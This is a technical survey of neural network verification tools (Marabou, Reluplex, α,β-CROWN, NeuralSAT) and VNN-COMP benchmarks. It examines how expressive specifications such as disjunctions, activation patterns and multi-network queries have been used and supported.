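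An "unsatisfiable" verdict here doesn't rule out every collision or loop, for two reasons. First, the queries required the winning action to beat the others by a margin. For collisions, Amir and colleagues set a margin larger than the gap between the best and second-best actions in 75% of the decisions they sampled. For loops, they divided that margin by the number of steps. The two networks that passed every check may therefore still collide or loop when the scores are closer. Second, Amir and colleagues describe the full-circle property as applying when the robot has "at least one escape direction". That condition is an "or" over the sensors, but their encoding requires every reading to be at least 0.2, which leaves room on all sides. The loops that Marabou found are still valid counterexamples, but the proofs don't cover a robot with an obstacle close to one side.

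Wu and colleagues write that Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based attacks, which search for bad inputs by following the network's slopes, found none. Amir and colleagues compared Marabou with such attacks only on collisions, because they considered the attacks unsuitable for checking several steps. The attacks found 1,421 collision violations and Marabou found 2,126. Amir and colleagues also note that they could have used other verifiers instead of Marabou.

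### Activation patterns

An activation pattern requires some hidden neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The specification is that every input with this pattern receives a particular label. "Whenever h₂ is 0, C beats B" is a similar claim about the small classifier, with one neuron in the pattern. It holds because B is then 0 and C is at least 2.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) proved such claims with Reluplex, which they first had to modify to accept constraints on hidden neurons. They studied one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. For each layer, they recorded which neurons were active on each input and trained a decision tree to predict the network's advice from this record. Each path through the tree gave a candidate pattern, which they could then try to prove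 with Reluplex.

One pattern in the fifth layer predicted "clear of conflict" and covered 109,417 of the inputs. Reluplex proved a stricter version of it within five minutes, after two rounds of adding neurons to the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues then broke part of the same pattern into smaller claims that also fixed the neurons in the earlier layers. They proved 3,600 of these claims, at an average of one minute each. Together, the proved claims covered only 5,532 inputs.

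The smaller claims cover so little because each describes a single convex region of the input space, whereas a pattern in a later layer describes a union of many such regions. The four layers before the fifth contain 200 ReLUs, so one pattern could stand for an "or" of up to 2²⁰⁰ regions, though most of these would be empty. A specification that refers to hidden neurons can therefore use a conjunction in place of a disjunction over inputs that would be too long to write out.

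Gopinath and colleagues also used the pattern as an intermediate step in proofs. To show that every input in a region gets the advice "clear of conflict", they proved that every such input has the pattern, and that every input with the pattern gets the advice. For one region, proving the property directly with Reluplex took 31 minutes. With a pattern of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, the two proofs took two and five minutes.

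The query for the first half contains an "or", because a counterexample needs only one of the 48 neurons to be in the wrong phase. The "or" has 48 alternatives, more than in any of the original aircraft properties, but they form a flat list, and the whole step took only two minutes.

In two other regions, no single pattern covered all the sample inputs. Gopinath and colleagues took the best pattern and, for each input it covered, collected that input's pattern extended back to the first layer. The query was then a disjunction of these patterns, which they split into separate checks and ran in parallel.

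Patterns can also lead to specifications that nobody had thought of. Gopinath and colleagues turned some of their patterns into boxes of inputs, such as a range of distances, angles and speeds for which the network always outputs "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that some of these were valid and new. This partly addresses Albarghouthi's worry that users may not know what to ask.

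In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues used Marabou for patterns that span all the hidden layers. A label's pattern includes a neuron as active if it is active on at least a share δ of the label's training images, and as inactive if it is active on at most a share 1 − δ. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that are active on all of those images or inactive on all of them. Lowering δ adds neurons, so fewer inputs fit the pattern.

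They checked three kinds of claim:

- Every input with a label's pattern receives that label.
- Every input that has the pattern and also lies within a set distance of a given image receives the label.
- No input has the patterns of two different labels.

The first two contain the usual "or" over rival labels. The third is a plain conjunction for each pair of labels and places no constraint on the outputs.

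The networks were much larger than those for the robot. There were two classifiers of handwritten digits, one with four layers of 256 neurons and one with six, and a classifier of small colour photographs with 2,568 ReLUs. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every input with the pattern for the digit 1 is classified as a 1. This pattern fits 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. For the other digits, patterns with the same δ fit between 71% and 82% of the test images. Marabou also proved that no input fits the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1 every pair of patterns shared an input.

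The constraints on hidden neurons helped make these queries tractable. Once a pattern fixes the phase of a ReLU, the solver never has to split on it, and Geng and colleagues replaced those ReLU constraints with linear ones. Adding a second copy of a network has the opposite effect on difficulty, because it adds ReLUs that may need splitting.

A pattern can also make a claim easier to prove by making it weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images for which other tools had found counterexamples within a distance of 0.05. With patterns at δ = 0.99, all seven became provably robust at that distance, and six at 0.3. The patterns exclude the known counterexamples from the claim. An attacker can still use those images, although a system could notice that they don't fit the pattern. With δ = 0.9, the patterns fit fewer than 15% of the test images of any digit.

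Unlike Amir and Katz, these researchers did not co-write the description of Marabou 2.0. They report that encoding patterns required "little to no changes" to Marabou, which is good evidence that outsiders could use the range of specifications it supports. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a later paper on the same idea, says that the field concentrates on larger networks and has largely overlooked the search for meaningful specifications.

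### A scheduler that users might cheat

Decima is a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. A job consists of stages, some of which have to wait for others to finish. Decima scores every stage that is ready to run and starts the one with the highest score. It is a graph neural network, so it computes a summary of each stage from the stage's own features and those of connected stages.

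Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether the job scheduler Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that no user can get a job started sooner by misstating its needs. They fixed a set of waiting jobs and chose one whose owner might cheat. They let the owner multiply the stated duration and number of tasks of each ready stage by up to 20, as long as the average duration per task didn't fall. This condition links two inputs, but it is linear because the true values are known constants. The property holds if none of that job's stages becomes the next to run.

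Here the "or" appears in the query. Suppose the cheat's job has stages 4 and 5 ready, the other jobs have stages 1 and 2 ready, and pᵢ is the score of stage i. A counterexample must satisfy

(p₄ > p₁ and p₄ > p₂) or (p₅ > p₁ and p₅ > p₂).

This is the form that Marabou's disjunction constraint accepts. It also splits into one conjunctive query for each of the cheat's ready stages. In 92 of the 298 test queries, the cheat had at least four ready stages.

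The networks were by far the largest of the three main applications. Written out as ordinary layers, Decima had 140 of them, with a median of 5,845 activations for five jobs and 10,997 for ten. Plain bound propagation gives very loose bounds over so many layers. Wu, Barrett and colleagues therefore alternated between forward and backward passes. The forward pass computes bounds from the inputs. The backward pass assumes that the property fails and uses linear programs to compute the resulting bounds on each hidden neuron. If the two sets of bounds contradict each other, no counterexample exists. Where the bounds didn't settle a query, Gurobi completed the search.

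Like Planet's method of tightening bounds with the user's constraints, the backward pass needs a conjunction.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues merged the alternatives to avoid a separate run for every stage. Decima scores each stage by applying the same small network to that stage's summary. Suppose each summary is a single number, and the summaries of the cheat's three stages lie between −2 and 2, between −1 and 3, and between 3 and 5. The researchers replace the three with one imaginary stage whose summary can be anywhere between −2 and 5. If the imaginary stage can never win, none of the real ones can. If it can, they remove the real stage whose removal shrinks the range most, check that one separately and try again with the rest. This is a fourth way to handle an "or", besides separate runs, clauses in the solver and extra layers. On the 66 ten-job queries with at least four ready stages,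 merging cut the total time from 33,061 seconds to 16,028.

The tool solved 275 of the 298 queries within an hour each, using alternating passes and Gurobi but not merging. Wu, Barrett and colleagues report 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 unanswered queries, which add up to 305 rather than 298. Either way, Decima resisted cheating in most but not all of the cases, which they had selected to be difficult.

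Wu, Barrett and colleagues also checked five scheduling decisions in a row, which is the strongest case for Boolean structure among these applications. At each step, Decima may start any of several stages, depending on what the cheat has claimed, and each choice changes the input for the next step. The number of possible sequences therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. They wrote their own search, which extends a sequence one stage at a time, using the verifier to find which stages could come next given the earlier choices. This search replaces the one a SAT solver would do if each step were written as a disjunction.

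Each step also adds another copy of the network. A straightforward encoding timed out on 15 of 55 starting states, with a two-hour limit. An encoding that reused the parts of the network for unchanged jobs finished on all 55. A cruder encoding that discarded the earlier steps was faster but allowed impossible sequences. In one case it explored 203 sequences when only two were possible. Of the 30 starting states where it made this error, the exact encoding proved the five-step property for 22 and found violations for the other eight.

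It is unclear how much of this Marabou did. Haoze Wu is the first author of both papers. The 2022 paper presents a separate tool called vegas, and includes the 2019 version of Marabou among tools that couldn't handle such networks "without significant implementation overhead". In the later paper, Wu and colleagues credit Marabou with the result and explain that Marabou's Python interface made it possible to enter Decima's unusual structure by hand. Marabou 2.0 offers the forward-backward analysis as an option, so the method may have moved into Marabou after the first experiments.

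### Weather, repairs and smaller networks

A uniform haze or a change in brightness can be specified with only linear constraints between inputs. For brightness, a query can add one variable b and set every pixel to its original value plus b. All the pixels then have to change together, as they largely did in Ehlers's model of stains on scanned paper.

A change of weather has no such simple formula. Wu and colleagues describe a project by several of the same researchers that used a generative model, a network trained to produce images under the changed conditions. The query sets this network's outputs equal to the classifier's inputs and tests whether the label can change. Marabou's Python interface can load both networks together, and the only "or" in the query is the usual one over rival labels. The same project produced the procedure that Marabou 2.0 uses to refine its approximations of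 smooth activation functions. With these functions, the queries went beyond piecewise-linear constraints, but only inside the networks.

Network repair looks for the smallest change to the weights that corrects a known mistake. The input is fixed and the weights are the unknowns. If only one layer may change, the values that enter it are constants, so its weighted sums are linear in the new weights and a solver for linear and ReLU constraints can handle them. If the correct label only has to score higher than every other label on one input, the constraints form a conjunction and no disjunction is needed.

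Pruning removes neurons while keeping the outputs within a given margin of the original ones. In the simplest case, the verifier checks whether a hidden neuron can ever be active, and if it can't, removing it changes nothing. Comparing the original network directly with the smaller one would require putting both in the same query, along with the same two-way "or" for each output that global robustness needs.

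The explanations in the table, by contrast, required no richer specifications. The method searches for a small set of pixels that determines the label whatever values the others take. Each query fixes some pixels, lets the rest vary within a box and checks whether the network can output another label. The method is demanding only because it calls the verifier many times.

### What a faster Marabou changed

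Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications: back-and-forth loops, activation patterns, haze and explanations. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

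The early version had no disjunction ("or") constraint, yet it could accept all 745 queries in the comparison, so none of them depended on one. Wu and colleagues chose applications that both versions supported, so the comparison isn't evidence about queries that the early version would have rejected. But they don't mention the disjunction constraint in their summaries of the other applications.

Marabou 2.0 was fast enough to answer some loop queries that the early version of Marabou could not finish. On five robot networks saved at different points in a single training run, the early version reached the one-hour limit every time, while Marabou 2.0 proved in 6 to 14 minutes that none of them had a back-and-forth loop. On another network, Marabou 2.0 found a loop in half a second, where the early version had needed 29 minutes. When a loop existed, the early version sometimes happened to find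 it sooner. In one case it took 0.4 seconds and Marabou 2.0 took 36.

Several changes led to the improvement. At each stage of the search, Marabou 2.0 adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being satisfied and looks for values that bring this total to 0, whereas Reluplex repaired one ReLU at a time. Marabou 2.0 also runs bound propagation, the technique its faster rivals were built on, at every stage. To do so for a loop query, which contains several copies of the network, it works out from the constraints alone how the copies connect and treats them as one long network.

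## Can bound-propagation verifiers answer the same queries?

Bound-propagation verifiers can answer most of the same queries. α,β-CROWN, the leading bound-propagation verifier, accepts "or" in conditions on inputs and outputs, and it solves all ten aircraft properties from 2017. It has also solved queries that compare outputs with inputs, cover regions that aren't boxes or involve several networks, although users often had to build these constraints into the network first. The main exception is constraints on hidden neurons, which α,β-CROWN's algorithm uses constantly but which users could not state in the standard query format.

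Most of the evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) ranked Marabou third and NeuralSAT, a newer tool built on DPLL(T), eighth and last. A year later, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked NeuralSAT second, and Marabou no longer took part.

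Marabou was absent from VNN-COMP again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, scored 2,279. PyRAT scored 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726.

The 2026 benchmarks include examples of nearly every kind of richness:

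| Kind of richness | Benchmark | How the query expresses it | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" over inputs and outputs | ACAS Xu | Directly | 186 of 186 |
| Large Boolean formulas | SAT ReLU | Formula built into the network | 100 of 100 |
| Atoms that mix inputs with outputs | LinearizeNN | Inputs copied to the output layer | 60 of 60 |
| Regions that aren't boxes | LSNC-ReLU | Limits on an extra output | 80 of 80 |
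| Two different networks | Distribution shift | Networks merged into one file | 72 of 72 |
| Nonlinear arithmetic | ml4acopf | Formulas built into the network | 68 of 69 |
| Constraints on hidden neurons | None described | – | – |

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 can express

VNN-LIB 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose SMT solvers, so the bound-propagation tools already read queries written in SMT-LIB. A query is a list of assertions that must all hold. Names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. The operator comes first, so `(<= Y1 Y0)` means Y1 ≤ Y0.

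The competition rules allow disjunctions of conjunctions in the conditions on both inputs and outputs. This is enough for property 6 of the aircraft networks, which has two input boxes and four ways to fail. Here X1 is the direction of the intruder, Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict" and the system chooses the lowest score:

```
; bounds on X0, X2, X3 and X4 go here
(assert (or
  (and (>= X1 0.7) (<= X1 3.141592))
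  (and (>= X1 -3.141592) (<= X1 -0.7))))
(assert (or
  (<= Y1 Y0)
  (<= Y2 Y0)
  (<= Y3 Y0)
  (<= Y4 Y0)))
```

(This version counts a tie as a violation, so it is slightly stricter than the original property.)

The format is much more limited in what a query can refer to, since it allows only one network and has no names for hidden neurons. Accounts differ on its support for arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 couldn't express, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 provides the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both may be right in practice, because version 1.0 never had a formal syntax and solvers implemented incompatible variants, so one tool might accept a sum of two inputs and another reject it.

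### Refuting each alternative

To refute the query for property 6, a bound-propagation tool must prove that four differences, such as Y1 − Y0, are positive throughout each of the two boxes. This requires eight bounds, and the four for each box can share the same bounds on the hidden neurons.

An "and" inside an alternative can be more awkward. If one atom is impossible everywhere in the box, so is the whole conjunction, but sometimes no single atom is. In the small classifier from the first section, take the query "B ≥ 1 and C ≥ 3". It requires both h₂ and h₃ to be at least 1, which can't happen because h₂ is positive only when x₁ > x₂ and h₃ only when x₂ > x₁. Yet each atom is possible on its own. A tool that bounds them one at a time has to split:

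- If h₂ is inactive, B is 0, which refutes B ≥ 1.
- If h₂ is active, x₁ is at least x₂, so h₃ is 0 and C is 2, which refutes C ≥ 3.

Planet could refute this query without splitting, because it used all the constraints together to tighten its bounds. α,β-CROWN gained a comparable step in 2025 with Clip-and-Verify. Its developers say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that Clip-and-Verify discards parts of the search region that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons.

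The competition's aircraft benchmark has 186 queries, covering the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including property 1 on the four networks where Reluplex had timed out.

The competition's results identify queries only by number, but the last six verdicts agree with Reluplex's wherever it had an answer, so they almost certainly belong to properties 5 to 10, the six with an "or", in order. These are the times for Vibecheck:

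| Property | Conjunctive queries | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5.4 h | 5.86 s | Holds |
| 6 | 8 | 50 h | 8.40 s | Holds |
| 7 | 2 | Timeout | 1.53 s | Fails |
| 8 | 3 | 11 h | 1.25 s | Fails |
| 9 | 4 | 28 h | 4.77 s | Holds |
| 10 | 4 | 5.5 h | 4.57 s | Holds |

Vibecheck ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor, so the comparison exaggerates how much the algorithms have improved. Still, these tools can almost certainly handle the "or" in the original properties. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex could not settle.

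None of these properties has more than eight alternatives, so they don't test heavy Boolean structure. The SAT ReLU benchmark tests it with 100 queries that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Splitting a 500-clause formula by hand would produce 3⁵⁰⁰ conjunctive queries. The benchmark instead encodes the formula in the network, using constructions inspired by the NP-completeness proof for Reluplex. One output, y₁, is at least 1 when the formula is satisfied, and another, y₂, is positive when any input is not 0 or 1. The query is then "y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0".

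α,β-CROWN solved all 100, and half of these required a proof that no solution exists. Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool called Bright did the same. These formulas are small for a modern SAT solver, and α,β-CROWN can use mixed-integer programming on small networks, so bound propagation may not deserve all the credit. But a user with a complicated Boolean specification could evidently get an answer without an SMT-based tool.

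Shriver has entered a new verifier, Agate, that automates this kind of translation by turning the network and the whole specification into a single model. A bug in its counterexample output left it with no points in 2026, so its score doesn't show how well the approach works.

### Input regions and hidden neurons

LinearizeNN shows how users deal with an atom that mixes inputs and outputs. It concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark's creators had approximated the network with simpler linear models and wanted to know whether its output y stayed close to them. For each model, the specification has the form

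Mx + b + l ≤ y ≤ Mx + b + u,

where x is the input, M and b define the model, and l and u set the permitted error. VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express this, so they added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that calculates the required combination. Nine tools solved all 60 queries.

The same method works for a slanted input region such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. A user can add an output equal to x₁ + x₂ and require it to be at most 5. This expresses the intended query because a counterexample must satisfy every condition, whether the condition is on inputs or outputs. However, a verifier that computes its bounds from the input box alone will waste time on inputs outside the region.

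Bound propagation can use the slanted constraint as well. In the small classifier, suppose the specification is "A is at least 2x₁ + 2 wherever x₁ ≤ x₂". On the box, A equals x₁ + x₂ + 3, so the quantity to bound is

A − 2x₁ − 2 = x₂ − x₁ + 1.

Over the whole box this falls as low as −3. In the region that matters, though, x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding a non-negative multiple of it can only lower the quantity. Adding it once gives

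(x₂ − x₁ + 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 1.

The original quantity is therefore at least 1 throughout the region, and the specification holds.

This example also constrains a hidden neuron, because h₂ is 0 exactly when x₁ ≤ x₂. Whenever α,β-CROWN splits on a ReLU, it has to add a condition like this to each half of the search. The β in its name refers to the multipliers it uses to include these conditions in the bounds. The α refers to the slopes, from 0 to 1, of the lines that bound undecided ReLUs from below. The tool adjusts both to tighten the bounds.

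So a specification that fixes the phases of some neurons, like the activation patterns that users checked with Reluplex and Marabou, should suit α,β-CROWN's algorithm well, because the search would start with some of the splits already made. VNN-LIB 1.0 gave users no direct way to write such a specification, although they could copy the neuron to an output, as with Planet. None of the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce mentions a constraint on a hidden neuron, so the competition doesn't show how well today's tools would handle one.

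### Several networks in one file

To compare two runs in VNN-LIB 1.0, a user has to merge them into one network. Take the specification "raising x₁ by up to 1, and leaving x₂ alone, never lowers A". The merged network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and the increase d, which lies between 0 and 1:

1. A new first layer turns these into two pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + d, x₂).
2. Two copies of the classifier run side by side, with no connections between them.
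3. A new last layer subtracts the original score A from the new score A′.

The input region is now an ordinary box, and the query needs only one atom, which asks whether the output can be negative.

Merging doesn't have to lose the connection between the copies. Simple intervals do lose it: A lies between 3 and 11 and A′ between 3 and 12, so the difference could apparently be −8. Linear bounds express both scores in terms of the same three inputs, and the common terms cancel:

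A′ − A = (x₁ + d + x₂ + 3) − (x₁ + x₂ + 3) = d.

Since d is never negative, A never falls.

The cancellation is exact here because h₁ is active everywhere. The score B depends on h₂, a ReLU that can be active or inactive, and the best linear lower bound on the change in B is −2, although the true minimum is 0. The verifier then has to split on both copies of h₂. Merging stops the verifier from sharing bounds between the copies, which matters because a large network has many such neurons.

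The Marabou team proposed the distribution-shift benchmark, so it tests more directly whether bound-propagation tools can answer the queries that people used Marabou for. A generative network slants images of handwritten digits and passes them to a classifier, and the verifier checks whether the label stays the same across a range of slants. The Marabou project on changes of weather used the same arrangement. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and two other tools solved all 72 queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that looks for counterexamples with a standard attack and computes bounds without splitting, solved 61.

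In 2026, four new benchmarks required VNN-LIB 2.0, which accepts several networks and nonlinear operations. Each benchmark has 50 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved all 200 queries.

Two of the four sets appear to involve more than one run of an ACAS Xu network, though Ladner and colleagues don't describe them in detail. On the "isomorphic" set, α,β-CROWN produced 46 proofs and four counterexamples. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a keyword for declaring two networks isomorphic, so these queries probably compare networks that share a structure. If so, this is a large advance on 2017, when Reluplex could check two copies of a network only for networks with a few dozen neurons, though how large depends on the size of the input regions. The "monotonic" set is weaker evidence because all 50 of its queries have counterexamples, so none required a proof.

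In the nonlinear set, which is about adaptive cruise control, "solved" does not always mean that the tools agreed on the answer. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the 50 queries, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query received both answers. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the specification only within a small tolerance for rounding.

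### What the benchmarks ask for

Although the competition covers many kinds of richness, most of its queries are simple. The following table sorts the 24 benchmarks of the main track by what their creators wanted to check:

| Type of specification | Benchmarks | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays correct throughout a box | 9 | 2,083 |
| Other conditions on a network's outputs, such as the aircraft properties | 4 | 514 |
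| Conditions on a larger system, with its other parts merged into the network | 6 | 314 |
| Artificial tests of the verifiers | 4 | 312 |
| No description available | 1 | 150 |

About 62% of the queries check that a label stays correct. More than half of these come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks sort sentences into two classes, so its queries don't need an "or". The intended uses include safety filters for chatbots, but the verified regions are boxes around numerical representations of a sentence and its rewordings.

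The "other conditions" group includes NN4Sys, a set of networks for computer systems. Some of its queries check monotonicity by comparing the network's outputs on two inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 NN4Sys queries. An object-detection benchmark in the same group has a specification with an "or", because at least one of several candidate boxes must still identify the object with enough confidence. Taken literally, the specification's negation is an "and" of several "or"s, since every candidate must fail and each can fail through low confidence or a wrong class. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of the benchmark's 72 queries.

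The third row of the table applies most widely, even though its query files look simple. In a benchmark for safety certificates, for example, each file has only a box of inputs and two inequalities on the outputs. But the network contains a controller, a model of the system it controls, and the certificate meant to guarantee safety, so counting the logical operators in the query files would miss all three.

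### Specifications beyond the early tools

Power grids provide the clearest examples of specifications that early SMT-based verifiers couldn't handle. A grid operator must decide how much power each generator should produce, and a neural network can quickly predict a good solution. The ml4acopf benchmark tests whether such predictions satisfy four kinds of physical constraint, including the balance of power at each point in the grid and the capacity of each line.

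These limits involve products, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB 1.0 doesn't support trigonometric functions, so the benchmark's creators added a second part to the network that calculates how much a prediction violates each limit. The verifier then checks whether that violation can exceed a tolerance when power demand changes slightly. The creators also adjusted the queries so that a simple attack wouldn't find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 specifications and found counterexamples to six. Reluplex, Planet and the first Marabou could not have expressed these queries exactly, because they handled only linear arithmetic and piecewise-linear functions.

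α,β-CROWN can handle them because bound propagation needs only a pair of lines that enclose each function over the relevant range. For a sine, the tool can compute such lines just as it does for a ReLU, and split the range if they are too loose. Putting a nonlinear specification into the network therefore adds a few more functions of a familiar kind.

Lyapunov conditions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable, are a less clear-cut case. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, like an energy. If V falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system is stable. A counterexample is a state from which the next step does not lower V.

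The α,β-CROWN team's benchmark LSNC-ReLU checks such conditions for a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Each query covers a ring-shaped region, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where x is the drone's state. V is part of the merged network, so the query can limit it like any other output, even though the region isn't a box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT and NNV, another verifier, found only some of the counterexamples, and NeuralSAT has no result.

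This success doesn't prove that the early tools would have failed. For simplicity, the benchmark replaces the drone's true equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Reluplex could therefore have accepted the queries in principle, but nobody in the competition tested it on them. The proofs also apply only to the imitation, so extending them to the real drone would require a bound on the imitation's error. If the dynamics had included trigonometric functions, the early tools again couldn't have expressed the query exactly, because they were limited to linear arithmetic.

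### How the two families merged

By 2024 Marabou was partly a bound-propagation tool. It combined linear bounds with DeepSoI, the procedure that had replaced Reluplex's repairs. In their description for Brix and colleagues, Marabou's developers credit "a specialized convex optimization procedure" and abstract interpretation, a general theory of safe approximation that includes bound propagation, but don't mention SMT.

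On one benchmark, a set of vision transformers, Marabou computed bounds in the style of DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, and then passed the problem to Gurobi, without any SMT-style search. The α,β-CROWN team found that this combination could give wrong answers, because Gurobi sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when one was expected.

NeuralSAT started from SMT and approached the same design. It follows DPLL(T), with a SAT solver that learns from conflicts, but its theory solver uses approximations of the network instead of Reluplex's simplex steps. As in Planet, the SAT variables represent neuron phases.

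α,β-CROWN has adopted a form of learning too. Brix and colleagues reproduce its team's account of BICCOS, a method added in 2024 that draws new constraints from parts of the search the tool has already refuted. Suppose the tool has shown that no counterexample exists with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. Let p₁ and p₂ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The tool can then add the inequality

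p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0,

which excludes only the refuted combination. A SAT solver would learn the same fact as the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active". The inequality form has the advantage that α,β-CROWN can include it in its linear bounds.

These tools rely heavily on search. In the main track of 2026, SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, proved 544 specifications, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN and 1,639 for NeuralSAT. Better bounds explain part of the difference, but branching and learning from failed branches, which DPLL(T) handles in NeuralSAT, probably explain much of it.

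However, DPLL(T) has not given NeuralSAT a richer input language, since NeuralSAT reads the same VNN-LIB files as competing tools. Its changes in rank, from eighth to second to fourth, suggest that the architecture alone doesn't determine how well a tool performs. In 2026 NeuralSAT competed only in the main track, so every answer to the queries that required VNN-LIB 2.0 came from a tool that doesn't use DPLL(T).

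## Were richer specifications unwanted, or did tools and benchmarks discourage them?

Each explanation fits a different part of the field. For image classifiers, local robustness dominates mainly because nobody knows how to write a better specification, and a more expressive tool would have changed little. For networks whose inputs are physical quantities, people did want richer specifications, but tools and file formats made them hard to express. Those users nearly always needed specifications that could refer to more quantities, for example to relate outputs to inputs or to mention two networks. There is little sign that missing support for "or" deterred anyone.

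### How tools and benchmarks shape the questions

About 62% of the queries in the main track of the 2026 competition check that a label stays correct. People write queries that their tools accept, so this share is not reliable evidence of what they want. A researcher with a new algorithm has to compare it with rival tools, which requires benchmarks those tools can run. Most of these benchmarks concern robustness, so the new tool supports robustness first and becomes another robustness tool that the next researcher has to compare against. This cycle can continue for years even if nobody has decided that richer specifications are useless.

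Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) speed up branch and bound in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. They define a specification as a condition on the inputs plus one function of the outputs that must be positive. They call this form "sufficiently expressive for commonly-used properties", give local robustness as the example, and test their method on 500 problems from two standard image collections. This is reasonable for a paper about search speed, but such properties are common partly because this form can express them. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence of what users would specify if the form didn't limit them.

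The competition's timetable also favours familiar kinds of specification. The 2026 VNN-COMP call for participation set a May 8 deadline for new benchmarks, a May 29 vote to select benchmarks, and a June 30 deadline for teams to finish their tool scripts. Tool developers therefore had 53 days to support an unusual kind of specification if it was proposed on the last day.

The clearest case of a format limiting the use of richer specifications involves Neurify, a verifier that uses symbolic bound propagation. Its developers tested it on 200 properties of a self-driving network with 10,276 neurons. For 50 properties, the input region was a box around an image. The other 150 had regions that weren't boxes, 50 defined by L1 distance and 100 by changes in brightness and contrast. But the developers wrote the properties into Neurify's source code, and *DNNV* describes them as a "potentially great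 benchmark" that no other verifier had used because of its format. The early SMT-based tools had the same problem. Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties came with its own custom version of Reluplex.

A shared format helps only if people are willing to write in it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that robustness can be defined in one line of mathematics, but specifying it for a small image classifier takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0. Users also have to negate their specifications by hand before writing the query, and the format has no way to repeat a specification for every example in a dataset.

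### Why images attract robustness specifications

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) complain in *The CAISAR Platform* that research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness. They built CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language, partly to change this. But they also give the best argument for the focus on local robustness, which is that it still makes sense when a network's inputs are images or text, whereas specifying what the network should compute is then "often impractical—if not impossible".

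To specify that every image of a pedestrian receives the label "pedestrian", a query has to define which combinations of pixel values are images of pedestrians. A formula that did this would already be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled and assuming that very similar images should have the same label.

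More Boolean structure wouldn't help much in specifying the inputs a network will meet in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate them with small regions around the training examples. In principle this is an enormous "or" over the inputs, with one alternative per example, but the list is flat and each alternative is just another local robustness query.

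If this view is right, richer specifications should appear mainly where individual inputs mean something, whichever tool people use, and that is roughly what happened. The aircraft networks receive distances and angles, the robot receives laser readings, and Decima receives the sizes of jobs, so people could say what each network should do. When Marabou's users worked with images, they mostly checked whether the label stayed the same after some change, such as haze or different weather. Marabou's richer input language let them describe the change better but didn't help them define a correct label.

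The argument has limits, though, even for images. *DNNV* gives an example for a network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten labels. The specification is that whenever the network chooses "coat", the score for "pullover" should be at least as high as the score for "sneaker", which requires no definition of a coat. A counterexample is an input for which "coat" scores higher than the other nine labels and "pullover" scores below "sneaker", so the query is a plain conjunction. According to *DNNV*, Neurify's users would have had to write code and recompile the verifier to check this specification, and another tool, MIPVerify, could not accept it. A user who wanted to check it might well have settled for robustness instead.

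Tools may still have been an obstacle, despite the examples with physical inputs. Gopinath and colleagues had to modify Reluplex to make it accept constraints on hidden neurons, and the researchers who studied Decima encoded its structure by hand. Published applications come from people who were able and willing to do such work, so the record leaves out anyone who gave up.

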